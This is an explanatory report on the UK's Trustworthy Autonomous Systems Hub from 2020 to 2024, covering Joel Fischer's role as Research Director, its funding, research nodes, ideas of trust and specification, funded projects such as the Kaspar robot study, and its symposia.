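# Joel Fischer and the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, 2020 to 2024

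## What was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, and what was Joel Fischer's role in it?

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub coordinated a British research programme on machines and software that act with little human supervision. The University of Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London ran the Hub from September 2020 to August 2024. Its Director was Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, and its Research Director was Joel Fischer of Nottingham. Fischer works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing technology and how to design it around them.

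The Hub coordinated the wider TAS programme and also ran and funded its own research. The programme included six research projects, called nodes, that each studied one aspect of trustworthiness. "TAS research" can therefore mean work by Fischer, the Hub, or anyone else in the programme, which had more than 200 researchers at over 20 universities. Those figures come from the TAS UseCase Library, a collection of test scenarios that Hub researchers built.

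### Who paid, and why

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most British research grants, put £33 million from its Strategic Priorities Fund into the programme. Of that, £12 million was for the Hub, according to the University of Southampton's launch announcement, *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The other £21 million was for the nodes and the rest of the programme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of UKRI, managed the programme, which had grown out of the council's Big Ideas initiative.

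The three universities shared the Hub's £12 million. King's College London's record of the grant, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, puts the college's share at £2,167,330, about 18 per cent, and gives the dates as 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024. The TAS UseCase Library gives March 2025 as the end of the "TAS initiative". The most likely explanation is that other parts of the programme outlasted the Hub's grant.

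The official case for the spending was largely about adoption. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a project page from the Nottingham research institute Horizon Digital Economy Research, opens with genetically modified crops, fracking and global warming as subjects on which public opinion dramatically affected whole industries. The implied worry was that public opinion could do the same to autonomous systems. Derek McAuley, the institute's director, argued in the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) that people had to have reason to trust these technologies, because "only with adoption can they deliver the associated benefits to society". The business minister, Nadhim Zahawi, spoke of increasing people's confidence, and EPSRC's head of artificial intelligence and robotics, Anna Angus-Smyth, spoke of breaking down barriers.

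A programme with that purpose could slide into persuading the public to accept whatever industry builds. UKRI set a condition against this in *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, requiring the systems to work reliably for their purpose and appropriately within a legal, ethical and social context. Ramchurn also left open whether Britain should allow killer robots in its defence systems, and who should decide. He said he wanted the programme to take up both questions when he described the Hub's plans to Sean Riley in November 2020, in *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, an episode of the Hub's podcast *Living With AI*.

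### Partners and programmes

More than 60 organisations joined as partners at the launch. They included the insurer AXA, the BBC, Unilever, Shell, IBM, Microsoft Research, the defence companies BAE Systems, QinetiQ and Thales, and one government department, Culture, Media and Sport. Ramchurn hoped to double the number. He told Riley that the Hub's founders had asked a range of outside bodies, including industry, how to construct the research programme. He described the industrial partners as companies with an interest in building, supplying or servicing autonomous systems. So some of the organisations advising on the research also stood to gain from it. That is common in publicly funded engineering research, but it is relevant when the Hub counts industry interest as a success.

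The Hub had three programmes: research, advocacy and engagement, and skills. Ramchurn wanted the research programme to adapt as the nodes worked on their own topics, with the Hub starting new projects where it saw gaps and bringing in researchers from outside the programme to do them. It did this partly through small "pump-priming" grants. The advocacy and engagement programme publicised results, recruited partners, and asked the public which questions the researchers should address. The podcast was part of this work.

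Ramchurn thought the skills programme was the unusual part of the Hub, since research programmes of this kind seldom have one. He reasoned that trained people would remain after the grant ended. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* describes intended trainees ranging from legal experts to engineers, which fits Ramchurn's view that nobody can deal with trust from an engineering, legal or social-science position alone.

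Riley asked how anyone would know whether the Hub had succeeded. Ramchurn did not expect to solve every problem in four years. The results he hoped to see by the end included influence on how government regulates autonomous systems, some way of certifying them, frameworks that let industry deploy them safely at scale, and drones flying in civilian airspace. He also wanted a research community that could work together despite its disagreements. These goals are useful for judging the Hub because he set them before the results were known, though a research centre can only contribute to most of them.

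### What the Hub counted as an autonomous system

The launch announcements described autonomous systems as technologies that sense their surroundings, learn from them, adjust, and make decisions, largely or wholly without human control. Driverless cars and robots were the main examples. The Hub defined autonomous systems more broadly, as "systems involving software applications, machines, and people" that can take actions with little or no human supervision. Fischer gave this definition in an online talk to the programme's governance node, and the talk's abstract appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*.

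Ramchurn explained to Riley that a plane with some human input can count as an autonomous system, and so can a vehicle together with the people who adjust its settings and guide it to its destination. On that view, a researcher who tests the vehicle alone has tested only part of the system.

Riley asked how this differed from the automation people already have at home, such as a washing machine. Ramchurn answered that a washing machine is automated but not autonomous, because it follows specific rules in a controlled environment. Its owner trusts it because they know what will happen after they close the door. He then asked Riley to imagine telling a system only that he would like a holiday next week, and leaving it to choose the destination, the route and the hour to leave the house. The system would have to make these decisions without human involvement, and the traveller could not tell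 what it would base them on. It would also lack the traveller's preferences, which are hard to extract or state in full. Ramchurn saw a need both to help people convey what they want to a machine and to get the machine to explain what it has understood before it acts.

The boundary is less clear than the washing machine example suggests. Fischer, a panellist on the same episode, pointed out that the most advanced self-driving features of the time were autopilots that worked only under certain conditions, and that Tesla's required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A car that its driver must watch constantly hardly has "little or no human supervision". Yet Fischer said that getting the balance right between human beings and autonomous systems was central to what the Hub was trying to do. The Hub's researchers did not read the definition strictly. Doing so would have excluded some of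 the cases that interested the Hub most.

Fischer's seminar shows how wide the net was. Some autonomous systems, he argued, were already pervasive, algorithmic decision-making among them, while others, such as autonomous vehicles, were only emerging. He then listed what had happened when such systems went wrong:

- the downgrading of A-level results (A-levels are the main school-leaving exams in England; in 2020, when the pandemic stopped pupils from sitting them, a statistical model lowered many of the grades their teachers had proposed)
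- the spread of hate speech
- wrongful conviction
- fatal accidents

Only the last of these examples brings to mind a robot or a vehicle. In the A-level case, officials chose a model, applied it to teenagers' grades, and withdrew the results after a public outcry. Better engineering alone would not have settled whether it was fair to grade pupils that way. Fischer concluded from the whole list that the work needed social scientists, humanities scholars and lawyers as well as computer scientists and engineers.

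The abstract for Fischer's talk, "What we talk about when we talk about Trustworthy Autonomous Systems", is undated, but he probably gave the talk in the programme's first year. The University of Edinburgh's *Previous Seminars and events*, which appears to run from newest to oldest, lists it second from the bottom, several places below a talk by John Downer of Bristol. The university's *Governance Node Seminar* (2021) dates Downer's talk to 22 September 2021.

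### Who led what

Ramchurn directed the Hub from its launch and was still director at its closing showcase in March 2024. Each partner university also had its own lead. Nottingham's lead in June 2020 was McAuley, whose team came from computing, engineering, law, medicine, psychology and sociology. The lead at King's was the computer scientist Luc Moreau, the principal investigator on the college's part of the grant. He had ten co-investigators from departments including informatics, law, accounting and immunobiology.

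By 2024, Fischer was one of several senior figures under Ramchurn. TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for the March event in London, lists him as Research Director, along with Carmine Ventre of King's as Deputy Director, Michael Boniface of Southampton as Impact Director, and Andy Wright as chair of the Hub's board.

It is unclear when Fischer became Research Director. He was involved in the Hub before it opened. The University of Nottingham's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020), a page last updated on 24 July 2020, lists him as the contact, without a title. That November, Riley introduced him to listeners only as an associate professor, and Ramchurn named McAuley and Moreau as the people who led the Hub with him. Fischer's biography at the University of Nottingham includes the Research Director post but no starting date. The showcase programme shows that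 he held the post in March 2024, by which time he was a full professor. He may have held it from the beginning, which would fit with the overview he gave the governance node, but neither his biography nor the launch announcements confirm this.

They also don't set out the duties of the post. The title suggests responsibility for the research programme rather than for engagement or skills, and Fischer's public appearances are consistent with that. In the seminar he presented research from across the programme, well beyond his own studies. At the showcase he and his Nottingham colleague Alan Chamberlain hosted the session on the cultural and creative industries, which included artists and researchers who had used robots in unusual ways. He also chaired the closing panel, on future challenges, with Ramchurn and speakers from BAE Systems, the self-driving company Oxa, the University of Bristol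 and two research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work. These appearances are good evidence that Fischer spoke for the Hub's research, but poor evidence of how much of it he shaped, since someone can chair a panel without having chosen the projects.

### What Fischer brought to the post

Before the Hub, Fischer studied how people use technology outside the laboratory. He did his doctorate at Nottingham's Mixed Reality Lab from 2008 to 2011, with a thesis on when people are receptive to interruptions from their mobile devices. His supervisors, Steve Benford and Chris Greenhalgh, both later appeared at the Hub's showcase. His University of Nottingham staff profile, *Joel Fischer*, lists his methods as ethnography (observing people at length in their own settings), participatory design, building prototypes, and studying technology in use. He often draws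 on ethnomethodology, which examines how people make sense of ordinary activities and keep them in order, and on conversation analysis, which examines talk in a similar way, turn by turn.

The closest forerunner of Fischer's Hub work was ORCHID, an EPSRC project that ran from January 2011 to June 2016. It studied "human-agent collectives", groups in which people and software agents work together, an idea very close to the Hub's later definition of an autonomous system. On his University of Nottingham research page, Fischer describes working on two applications, home energy and disaster response. For home energy, he and his colleagues put software agents into real households and wrote up one such study as *Doing the Laundry with Agents*. For disaster response, the team did fieldwork with Rescue Global, a London-based relief organisation, and built AtomicOrchid, a game played partly in the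 physical world that simulates aspects of a disaster so that researchers can watch a team coordinate. A later version added a software agent that helped with the planning.

Fischer also worked with Southampton and the Centre for Sustainable Energy to help develop sensor kits for advisers who visit people struggling to heat their homes. From 2018 to 2020 he worked on robots and sensors for cleaning allergens from factory floors, in a project whose partners included a spice company. When he came to the Hub, he had spent about a decade watching people live and work with partly automated systems, and he already had a link to Southampton. He went on to Responsible AI UK, a UKRI-funded successor, while the Hub was still running.

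An exchange on the podcast shows the difference this background makes. Ramchurn had brought up the Nest thermostat, which learns what temperature a household likes, and a study in which users became unhappy with the automatic feature and switched it off. He thought this happened because family members have different preferences and one thermostat was setting the temperature for all of them. Fischer instead called the device a failure because it is "completely unaware of the social ways" in which people settle something as mundane as the heating. In his home, his partner turns the thermostat up when he is already comfortable, and neither of them gives it any thought. Christine Evers, a computer scientist at Southampton, replied that this was a problem of uncertainty, and that researchers were already working on machines that could predict shifting preferences among several people.

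If Evers is right, a better model of the household would fix the thermostat. Fischer's point is harder to address with a model, because a family may not have a preferred temperature to predict until its members have worked one out together, and a device that sets the temperature first takes over something they were doing for themselves. The exchange was brief and neither of them pressed the point, but it helps to explain why Fischer said later in the episode that "trustworthy by design" has no single meaning and depends on the application, the domain and the technologies.

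## What did the Hub mean by "trustworthy", and how did its nodes divide the problem?

The Hub set out to develop best practice for autonomous systems that are "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice by individuals, society and government". Horizon Digital Economy Research published that wording before the Hub opened, and the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* uses almost the same words. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system, while trust is people's willingness to rely on it, which can change even when the system doesn't.

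The Hub defined a system as trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation ensure that it generates positive outcomes and mitigates potentially harmful ones (Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn, 2022, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*). The definition includes operation, so a well-built system that someone runs badly does not qualify. It does not specify whose outcomes matter. For example, a delivery drone might save a customer a day's wait but film the neighbours on the way, and somebody has to decide how to weigh the benefit against the harm.

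People can distrust a system that deserves their trust. In *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021), the report of a workshop for a Hub project, a university lecturer describes drones that use cameras to avoid obstacles. The lecturer says the software usually takes a frame, checks it for obstacles and deletes it, but people don't believe this and worry about who is looking at the pictures.

People also trust systems that don't deserve it. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues mention systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (2023). The owner of such a system may have no complaint about how it runs. On the Hub's podcast, Riley asked why people still trust their tumble dryers after a well-known fault that could start fires. Fischer thought much of this trust came from experience. People take the dryer for granted and understand roughly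 what it does.

Sometimes trust changes because people's alternatives change. One participant in McGarry's workshop said that New Yorkers refused to ride in automatic lifts until a strike by lift operators left the stairs as the only alternative. If the story is true, people became willing to ride even though the lifts had not become any safer.

The programme's sponsors mainly wanted adoption, so it risked raising trust in systems that did not deserve it. In a later call for proposals, UKRI (2021) said both that people need to trust autonomous systems and that the systems need to be "demonstrably trustworthy". "Demonstrably" means that developers need to provide evidence that other people can examine.

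### Six nodes, and a seventh that never opened

UKRI originally planned seven nodes. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* lists their topics as trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation, with about £3 million for each. In November 2020, UKRI announced six nodes, none of them on responsibility, and did not say why.

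Three months later it opened a separate £3 million competition for up to four smaller projects on responsibility, to start in January 2022. They were to study, among other things, how people could trace responsibility for a system's decisions and failures. The programme therefore added responsibility more than a year after the other topics, with roughly the budget of a single node.

Mohammad Reza Mousavi, then at the University of Leicester, led the verifiability node, which studied how developers can check an autonomous system and produce evidence that it behaves as it should. Mousavi and colleagues wanted to check both reliability and "beneficiality", their term for whether the system's decisions benefit the people it serves. Their example is the robot in *The Terminator*, which people would prefer to be unreliable, given what it is trying to do.

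No single technique can check everything from a robot's motors to its planning software, so the node combined mathematical proof, simulation, testing and the monitoring of running systems. It tried its methods on a firefighting drone and a robot arm that helps people dress. The long-term idea was a "verified autonomy store" that would give developers components with evidence that each had passed its checks, and would recheck them after each update.

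Shane Windsor at the University of Bristol led the functionality node, which studied systems "that evolve in functionality" (TAS Node in Functionality, *Project team*). If a regulator approves a drone in March and the drone has learned new manoeuvres by June, it is unclear what the approval still covers.

The resilience node, led by Radu Calinescu at York, also dealt with change, but with changes that came from outside the system. Calinescu told the University of York that systems must adapt to unexpected situations while respecting social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural norms. Neeraj Suri of Lancaster led the security node until March 2024, when Corinne May-Chahal took over. The security node's final report (TAS-S, 2024) divides the work into securing the environment in which people use a system, the system's operations, and its users.

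Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt University led the trust node, which drew on psychology and cognitive science to study how people and robots can establish, maintain and repair trust. Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes making robots more transparent and "thereby" instilling trust in their users. But someone who sees clearly how a poor system reaches its decisions ought to trust it less.

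The governance and regulation node, led by Subramanian Ramamoorthy at Edinburgh, asked how to design rules and lines of responsibility along with the systems. According to Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*, the node planned to develop tools for studying how systems fail and case studies of its partners taking systems through regulatory approval. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* adds the aim of shortening certification time. That would help developers, but it would help the public only if the checks remained as good.

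### Why specification comes first

In September 2021, researchers from all parts of the programme held a workshop on how to write down what a trustworthy system must do, a problem that the nodes shared. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues turned the discussion into a list of ten open problems in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022).

Credit for the paper belongs to the wider programme, and mostly to the nodes. Its fifteen authors include Luc Moreau, who led the Hub's team at King's, and the node leaders Mousavi, Ramamoorthy and Windsor, but not Fischer or Ramchurn. The seven grants it acknowledges do not include the Hub's.

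The paper starts from the idea that every verification method compares a system with a specification, a detailed description of what the system should do. A tester needs to know which results count as failures, and a mathematician needs a statement to prove. Without a specification, a developer can't say whether the system behaved correctly.

Requirements are harder to write than they sound, as the authors show with a warehouse robot. An engineer writes a single requirement, that the robot must never hit a wall, and gives it to a program that tries to build a controller automatically. The program looks for a controller that meets the requirement whatever the surroundings do. Because the requirement doesn't say that walls stay still, these possibilities include a wall moving and hitting the robot. No controller can prevent that, so the program reports that the requirement is impossible to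 meet.

The engineer then adds the assumption (A) that walls do not move, which a human worker would know without being told. The task changes from guaranteeing that the robot avoids walls (G) whatever happens to guaranteeing G as long as A is true, and this new task has a solution. But the guarantee depends on the assumption, so if the warehouse installs a sliding partition, the proof may still be correct but no longer protect the robot.

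Engineers can at least hope to list most of their assumptions in a warehouse, but this is much harder on a road. Under Rule 163 of the Highway Code, the British guide to road rules, a driver who has overtaken should return to the left "as soon as you can" without cutting in. How soon is too soon depends on the speed, the weather and the other driver. If an engineer settles on a gap of two seconds, a verifier can establish that the car always leaves that gap, but not that two seconds is the correct reading of the rule. Learner drivers spend much of their training on such cases, and the driving test partly checks that they interpret the rules as everyone else does.

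The speakers for the six nodes' subjects each identified a different difficulty:

| Node | What is hard to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | How people will behave when they work with a system | People in an emergency tend to help those with whom they share an identity, which is hard to represent in software |
| Trust | A model of the user that stays accurate as the user changes | A child with a powered mobility device needs different help as they develop |
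| Functionality | Requirements for a system that changes in use | The aviation standards that the authors reviewed do not cover drones that learn |
| Verifiability | Vague or flexible requirements, in a form that a person or tool can check | Checks before launch cannot cover everything that a system later learns |
| Security | What the public believes and fears about a system | Pedestrians share the street with automated vehicles that they are not using |
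| Governance and regulation | The real intent behind a requirement | The only stated task for software that reads medical scans may be to match an expert |

The remaining four problems, which span the nodes, are explaining a system's decisions, updating specifications, dealing with gaps in them, and balancing conflicting demands. To illustrate the last, the authors imagine an automated car trying to cross a busy market square. The safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, which could take hours. Creeping forward gets the car across but is less safe. The authors conclude that "optimal safety does not imply optimal trust".

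That conclusion is reasonable, though the paper has no data on how the shoppers or the passengers would feel about either choice. It is a research agenda, which shows convincingly that these problems are difficult and leaves the solutions to later work.

### Fischer's thermostat

Ten months before the workshop, Riley had asked the podcast's panel what "trustworthy by design" meant. Fischer called this one of the Hub's key research questions and thought the answer depended on context. If he was right, nobody can finish a specification without studying where people will use the system.

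Fischer criticised the Nest thermostat for ignoring how a household negotiates its heating, and that criticism makes a good test. The checks that follow are an illustration, and neither Fischer nor the Hub ran them.

A verifier would start by asking for requirements. For example, the thermostat must keep the room within half a degree of its target, never let the pipes freeze, and respond at once when someone turns the dial. Tests and simulations could check all of this, given some assumptions about the house. Riley unintentionally supplied one, similar to "walls do not move", which is that the thermostat stays in the corner. His smart thermostat usually sits in a corner of the lounge, and the whole system goes wrong if anyone moves it.

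A regulator would care less about half a degree than about who is responsible if the device learns to save energy and leaves an elderly resident cold. The regulator would also ask whether the device records when the house is empty, who can see that record, and whether a tenant can overrule settings the landlord chose.

Someone who studies human behaviour would watch the family for a few weeks. They might see one partner turn up the heating, as Fischer's partner does. The software could classify this as a prediction error or a conflict between two users, though it is ordinary life for the couple. The observer would also notice if somebody quietly switched off the learning feature, and could ask why.

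The thermostat could satisfy the verifier and the regulator and still annoy everyone in the house, or a family might love a thermostat that leaks its records of when they are out. The observer's findings can sometimes become a new requirement, such as leaving the temperature alone for an hour after anyone changes it by hand, but that helps only if the household's habits are regular enough to turn into a rule. Paurav Shukla, a professor of marketing on the podcast's panel, wondered whether people's behaviour is too random for a device to fit in with it.

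### Trusting the people around the machine

One of the experts at McGarry's workshop had come across the heating problem in a system for a whole block of flats. Residents at the cold end might get the same heating as everyone else and still feel colder. The expert's group discussed how to explain the system's decisions in simple language to residents and the management company, and whether residents should help design the system.

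The online workshop brought together 22 experts, most of them academics, for about three and a half hours. They drew "trust maps" of particular systems, showing the people involved and the connections between them. McGarry, a researcher at Nottingham, concluded that trust is a "distributed concern" involving many relationships at once, and that "one size does not fit all". In a service that passes on friends' recommendations, for instance, a buyer has to trust the friend, the seller, the shopping site and the software that chose which friends to show.

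The maps can help designers find relationships they might forget. They are weaker evidence of how the public decides what to trust, because the participants were specialists talking about their own field. The project team planned to take the specialists' accounts to public consultations next.

Robotics researchers, mostly at Sheffield, reached a similar view in a different way. Cameron and Collins (2021), in *User, Robot, Deployer*, added a deployer to the usual pair of person and robot. The deployer is whoever the user believes is responsible for the robot being there, such as a manager who brings one into the workplace. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) developed the idea with Hub funding in *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*. They describe how each of the three influences the other two, and suggest that a worker who says "I don't trust that robot" may actually distrust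 the manager.

The model implies that laboratory studies may overstate how much people would trust a robot at work. University volunteers know that they can leave at any time and that the researchers have followed ethical rules, and their trust in the researchers may raise their trust in the robot. A warehouse worker whose employer has just installed the same robot has neither reassurance. Cameron and colleagues propose that deployers should earn trust themselves by letting users help decide how the robot will behave towards them.

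They present this as a theory, without an experiment to test it. The security node, TAS-S, reports that people's trust in autonomous systems correlated with their experience and with their trust in regulators and manufacturers. This offers some support for the idea that trust in a machine depends partly on the organisations behind it, though the simpler explanation that some people are more trusting in general would also fit.

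### Is "trust" the right word?

We normally trust people partly because we believe they mean well. A robot has no intentions, so it may make more sense to say that we rely on it, as we rely on a bridge. Cameron and colleagues cite research in which a sizeable share of respondents said that ideas such as "intention" and "benevolence" do not apply to robots.

Yet robots that apologise or make promises seem to affect people's trust. In one study that Cameron and colleagues describe, a robot's apologies made people more willing to use it but also made them think it less capable. Cameron and colleagues explain this by comparing the robot to a puppet. An audience can respond to the character while knowing that somebody else is behind it. On this view, trust exists *around* the robot rather than being directed *towards* it, and any judgement about good intentions should be about whoever deployed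 the robot.

This reply defends the word by conceding much of the objection. It fits the Hub's definition of an autonomous system, which includes people as well as machines, but it suggests that verifiers can establish only part of a system's trustworthiness. Checking a care robot's software can't show whether the care home bought the robot to help residents or to cut staff.

Another reply is to use "trust" in a narrower sense. Mousavi and colleagues define it as a belief or attitude that a system helps its user to achieve a goal, particularly under uncertainty. A person can trust a satnav in this sense without thinking it is kind. The programme did not keep to this sense. Mousavi and colleagues also ask what a system "intends", and Abeywickrama and colleagues say it is equally important that the system "trusts the human". Here "trust" can hardly mean more than the weight that software gives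 to a person's input, and a plainer word would have been better.

### Can anyone certify a standard that depends on context?

A certificate is useful because it holds wherever the product is used, so someone buying a kettle can look for the safety mark instead of testing the kettle. If what counts as trustworthy differs between a home and a hospital ward, an inspector who has assessed a system in one still knows little about whether it is trustworthy in the other, and the manufacturer can always blame a failure on the context.

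Riley asked Ramchurn whether the Hub was working towards a certificate. Ramchurn knew many people who wanted a "kite mark", after the British quality label, and said one of the Hub's goals was to define the best practices behind one. But he warned that a technology could be "tested to death" and still not work among people making decisions around it.

One answer is to certify a system for a stated use. Developers of self-driving vehicles already specify the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as on motorways, and Mousavi and colleagues expect them to add new uses gradually. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) suggest how a common standard could still apply across fields. They drew up eight categories of quality from the research literature: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability,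 "regulatability" and ethics. Where standards are missing, groups of experts in each field would decide which qualities it needs and how to rank them. A warehouse robot and a diagnostic program would then be assessed against the same list, but with different priorities.

This is a good answer for motorways and warehouses, where engineers can describe the conditions in advance. It is less convincing for homes, which differ from one another and change without notice. It also depends on standards, and while Chance and colleagues found standards for correct driving, those for the ethics of driving decisions were missing or only just emerging. A system that keeps learning would need checking throughout its working life. Chance and colleagues also deliberately set users' trust aside, so a certificate based on their model could show at most that a system was trustworthy in principle. Someone would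 still have to watch people use the system to find out whether they trusted it in practice.

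## How did the Hub fund projects and gather researchers, and what came of it?

According to King's College London, the Hub had £11.7 million in funding and set aside £4 million of it for pump-priming grants, which were small, short-term awards to start new research and partnerships. Grant winners could meet researchers from the nodes at the Hub's international symposium and closing showcase.

### Small grants for mixed teams

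The Hub opened one round of pump-priming on 2 August 2021, with terms set out in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme* (2021). Researchers could register from 11 October and submit bids between 8 and 24 November. The Hub would announce the winners in February 2022, and their projects had to start in March or on 1 April and last 12 months. It had money for eight to ten grants of £50,000 to £150,000 each. Each grant covered 80 per cent of a project's full cost, the usual share for British research councils, so a £150,000 grant supported a project costing £187,500.

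Every proposal had to bring together researchers from different disciplines, "particularly from social sciences, arts and humanities". With this rule, the Hub funded projects in line with Fischer's argument that engineers alone could not deal with failures such as the A-level results.

Twelve months is a short time for such a team, whose members have to learn one another's vocabulary. If they want to work with children or patients, they also need ethical approval and a school or hospital willing to take part. The money could pay for a first study, but hardly for a large trial.

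It is unclear how many of these projects the Hub funded in all. If it spent the whole £4 million and every grant fell within the 2021 range, it funded between 27 and 80.

The four responsibility projects were funded directly by UKRI, which offered each £400,000 to £700,000 over 30 months. Even the smallest of these grants would be more than twice the largest pump-priming grant. Reviewers read the proposals, and a panel then interviewed the strongest teams. The winners had to agree to work with the Hub and the nodes.

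The four teams met in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023 to compare early findings and look for common ground between computer science, robotics, philosophy, law and the social sciences. They published the result as a joint declaration. RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the wider programme.

### A robot that explains what it cannot see

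Kaspar Explains is a good example of a project funded by a pump-priming grant. Kaspar is a child-sized robot that researchers at the University of Hertfordshire designed for autistic children. Farshid Amirabdollahian, who leads the university's robotics group, joined the Hub through this project. He and his colleagues first reviewed nearly 18 years of work with the robot, as Holthaus, Lakatos and colleagues (2026) recount in *Kaspar Explains*. They chose to focus on visual perspective taking, the ability to work out what someone else can see from their position, because autistic children often find it hard and explanations seemed likely to help.

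The team turned this into games. In one, the child holds a cube with a different animal on each side, and Kaspar asks to see a particular animal. The child has to turn that side towards the robot, even though the child then sees a different animal. When a child got it wrong, Kaspar could explain why, for example that the cube was too close to its eyes for it to see the animal. To find the reason, the researchers built a causal model, a set of variables and equations for factors such as the picture's distance and angle and whether anything was blocking the robot's view.

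During the games, a researcher triggered Kaspar's explanations from a keyboard. The experiment could therefore test whether the explanations helped children, but not whether a school could rely on the robot to give them by itself. That second question is important for a programme about machines that act with little supervision.

Twenty adults first watched videos of the explanations and gave them good ratings. Ten autistic children aged seven to ten then had three sessions each at their school. One group heard explanations in the first and third sessions, and the other group heard them only in the second. With explanations, the children got 323 of 394 actions right, or 82 per cent. Without them, they got 238 of 338 right, or 70 per cent. Holthaus and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), which means that a gap at least this large would occur about one time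 in 25 if explanations made no difference.

That figure deserves some caution because the test treated the 30 sessions as independent, though they came from only ten children. The first session provides more persuasive evidence. None of the children had practised yet, and those who heard explanations did far better than those who did not (p = 0.003). The two groups did not differ significantly in either later session.

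Holthaus and colleagues conclude that causal explanations can help children understand perspective taking and retain what they have learned. The evidence for retention comes mainly from the group that started without explanations. About half of these children's actions were mistakes in the first session. The share fell to a fifth in the second, when Kaspar gave explanations, and stayed there in the third, when it did not. The children may have remembered the explanations, but they had also played the games twice by then, and practice alone could have produced the same pattern. It is also unclear whether Kaspar praised correct answers in the sessions without explanations or gave no feedback. If it gave none, some of the benefit may have come from the praise rather than the explanations.

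The project still did what pump-priming is meant to do, because a strong effect in the first session is a good reason to run a larger trial. Schools would need stronger evidence before they started buying robots.

### From disabled musicians to hospital triage

Several other projects involved disabled people or patients. The Hub chose Jess+, a musical robot for disabled musicians, as the first "TAS story" of its March 2024 showcase, where the Nottingham professor Craig Vear presented it. The Hub described the robot as breaking down barriers for people with disabilities. That was its purpose, and the musicians who played with it are best placed to judge whether it succeeded.

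Another grant led to a paper by White, Buxton, Liddiard and colleagues on disabled young people as "researchers, designers and makers", which appears in White Rose Research Online's *Items where Funder is TRUSTWORTHY AUTONOMOUS SYSTEMS HUB* (2025). It came out in 2025, after the Hub's grant had ended, and the main Kaspar article followed in 2026, so any count of the Hub's publications made in its closing months would not have included either.

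DAISY was a prototype for robot-assisted triage (sorting patients by urgency) in accident and emergency departments. The universities of York and Southampton developed it with the York and Scarborough hospitals, hoping to shorten waits and reduce doctors' workload, according to RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

TAS Hub filled 26 booths at the showcase with varied exhibits, including a robotic wheelchair, software for finding forest pests early, a robot head that translates between languages, and grippers that might pick up a paper crane without crushing it. Ramchurn called the event "a window into the early results", which was fair because many of the exhibits presented aims and demonstrations.

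The Hub devoted the second morning to skills and to responsible research and innovation (RRI), the practice of anticipating a project's social effects and involving the people affected while the work is under way. Its staff offered visitors tools for RRI and for equality, diversity and inclusion. One published method from the wider programme, by de Saille, Greenwood, Law and colleagues, uses Lego building sessions to help people discuss a technology they have a stake in. RRI tools are easy to produce but hard to evaluate. The useful test would be whether a team changed its design after using one, which visitors could not learn at a booth.

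### Edinburgh, then Austin

The pandemic had kept the Hub and the nodes from gathering their researchers in one place. Their first big chance to do so was TAS '23, the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh on 11 and 12 July 2023. The programme had nine sessions, 18 full papers, 33 posters and a strand of "creative provocations", according to Horizon CDT's *Student paper accepted to TAS’23*, a notice from a doctoral training centre at Nottingham. Fischer co-authored one of the papers, on autonomous systems for cats.

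The TAS Functionality node's *Call for Participation* shows that the Hub had asked for multidisciplinary work and offered travel grants to early-career researchers. Sharon Strover and Gina Neff gave plenary talks. Two contributions from the functionality node suggest how widely the subjects could vary. Sabine Hauert of Bristol spoke on "Trustworthy Swarms", which are large groups of robots that work together. Helen Smith, Jonathan Ives and Ariana Manzini contributed a scoping review, a broad survey of existing literature, on the ethics of trust and trustworthiness in autonomous systems. Such a review could help an engineer who wants people to accept a hundred robots in a warehouse and needs to know what would justify that acceptance.

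Smith also won an award for responsible research and innovation, with £4,000 towards her research. The nodes met for another day, the All Hands Meeting, to report on their year and hear plans for UKRI's new programme on responsible AI, according to the TAS Functionality node's *TAS community gathers for our first International Symposium*.

The organisers held the second symposium in Austin, Texas, from 16 to 18 September 2024, just over two weeks after the Hub's grant ended. Its general chairs were Liz Dowthwaite of the Hub and Justin Hart of Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas. In their call for participation, *CfP*, they widened the subject to include responsible and ethical AI and human-machine interaction.

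The series may have ended there. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), the programme that took over much of the Hub's work, lists no third TAS symposium in the 2025 timeline of its annual report. The timeline instead includes a new event, the UK AI Research Symposium, which RAi UK and two other research hubs held at Northumbria University that September. It drew 340 people from 59 institutions, and RAi UK (2025) reports more than 50 papers and over 100 posters. It was much bigger than TAS '23, but it covered AI research in general, not just autonomous systems.

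### Did the Hub reach its own goals?

In 2020 Ramchurn had told Riley that after four years he hoped to see influence on regulation, some form of certification, frameworks for safe use by industry, drones in civilian airspace, and a research community that could work together. The evidence is weakest for drones. The showcase had exhibits on controlling swarms and a talk about drones in warfare, but no booth about getting drones into everyday civilian airspace. That goal always depended more on aviation regulators than on a university programme.

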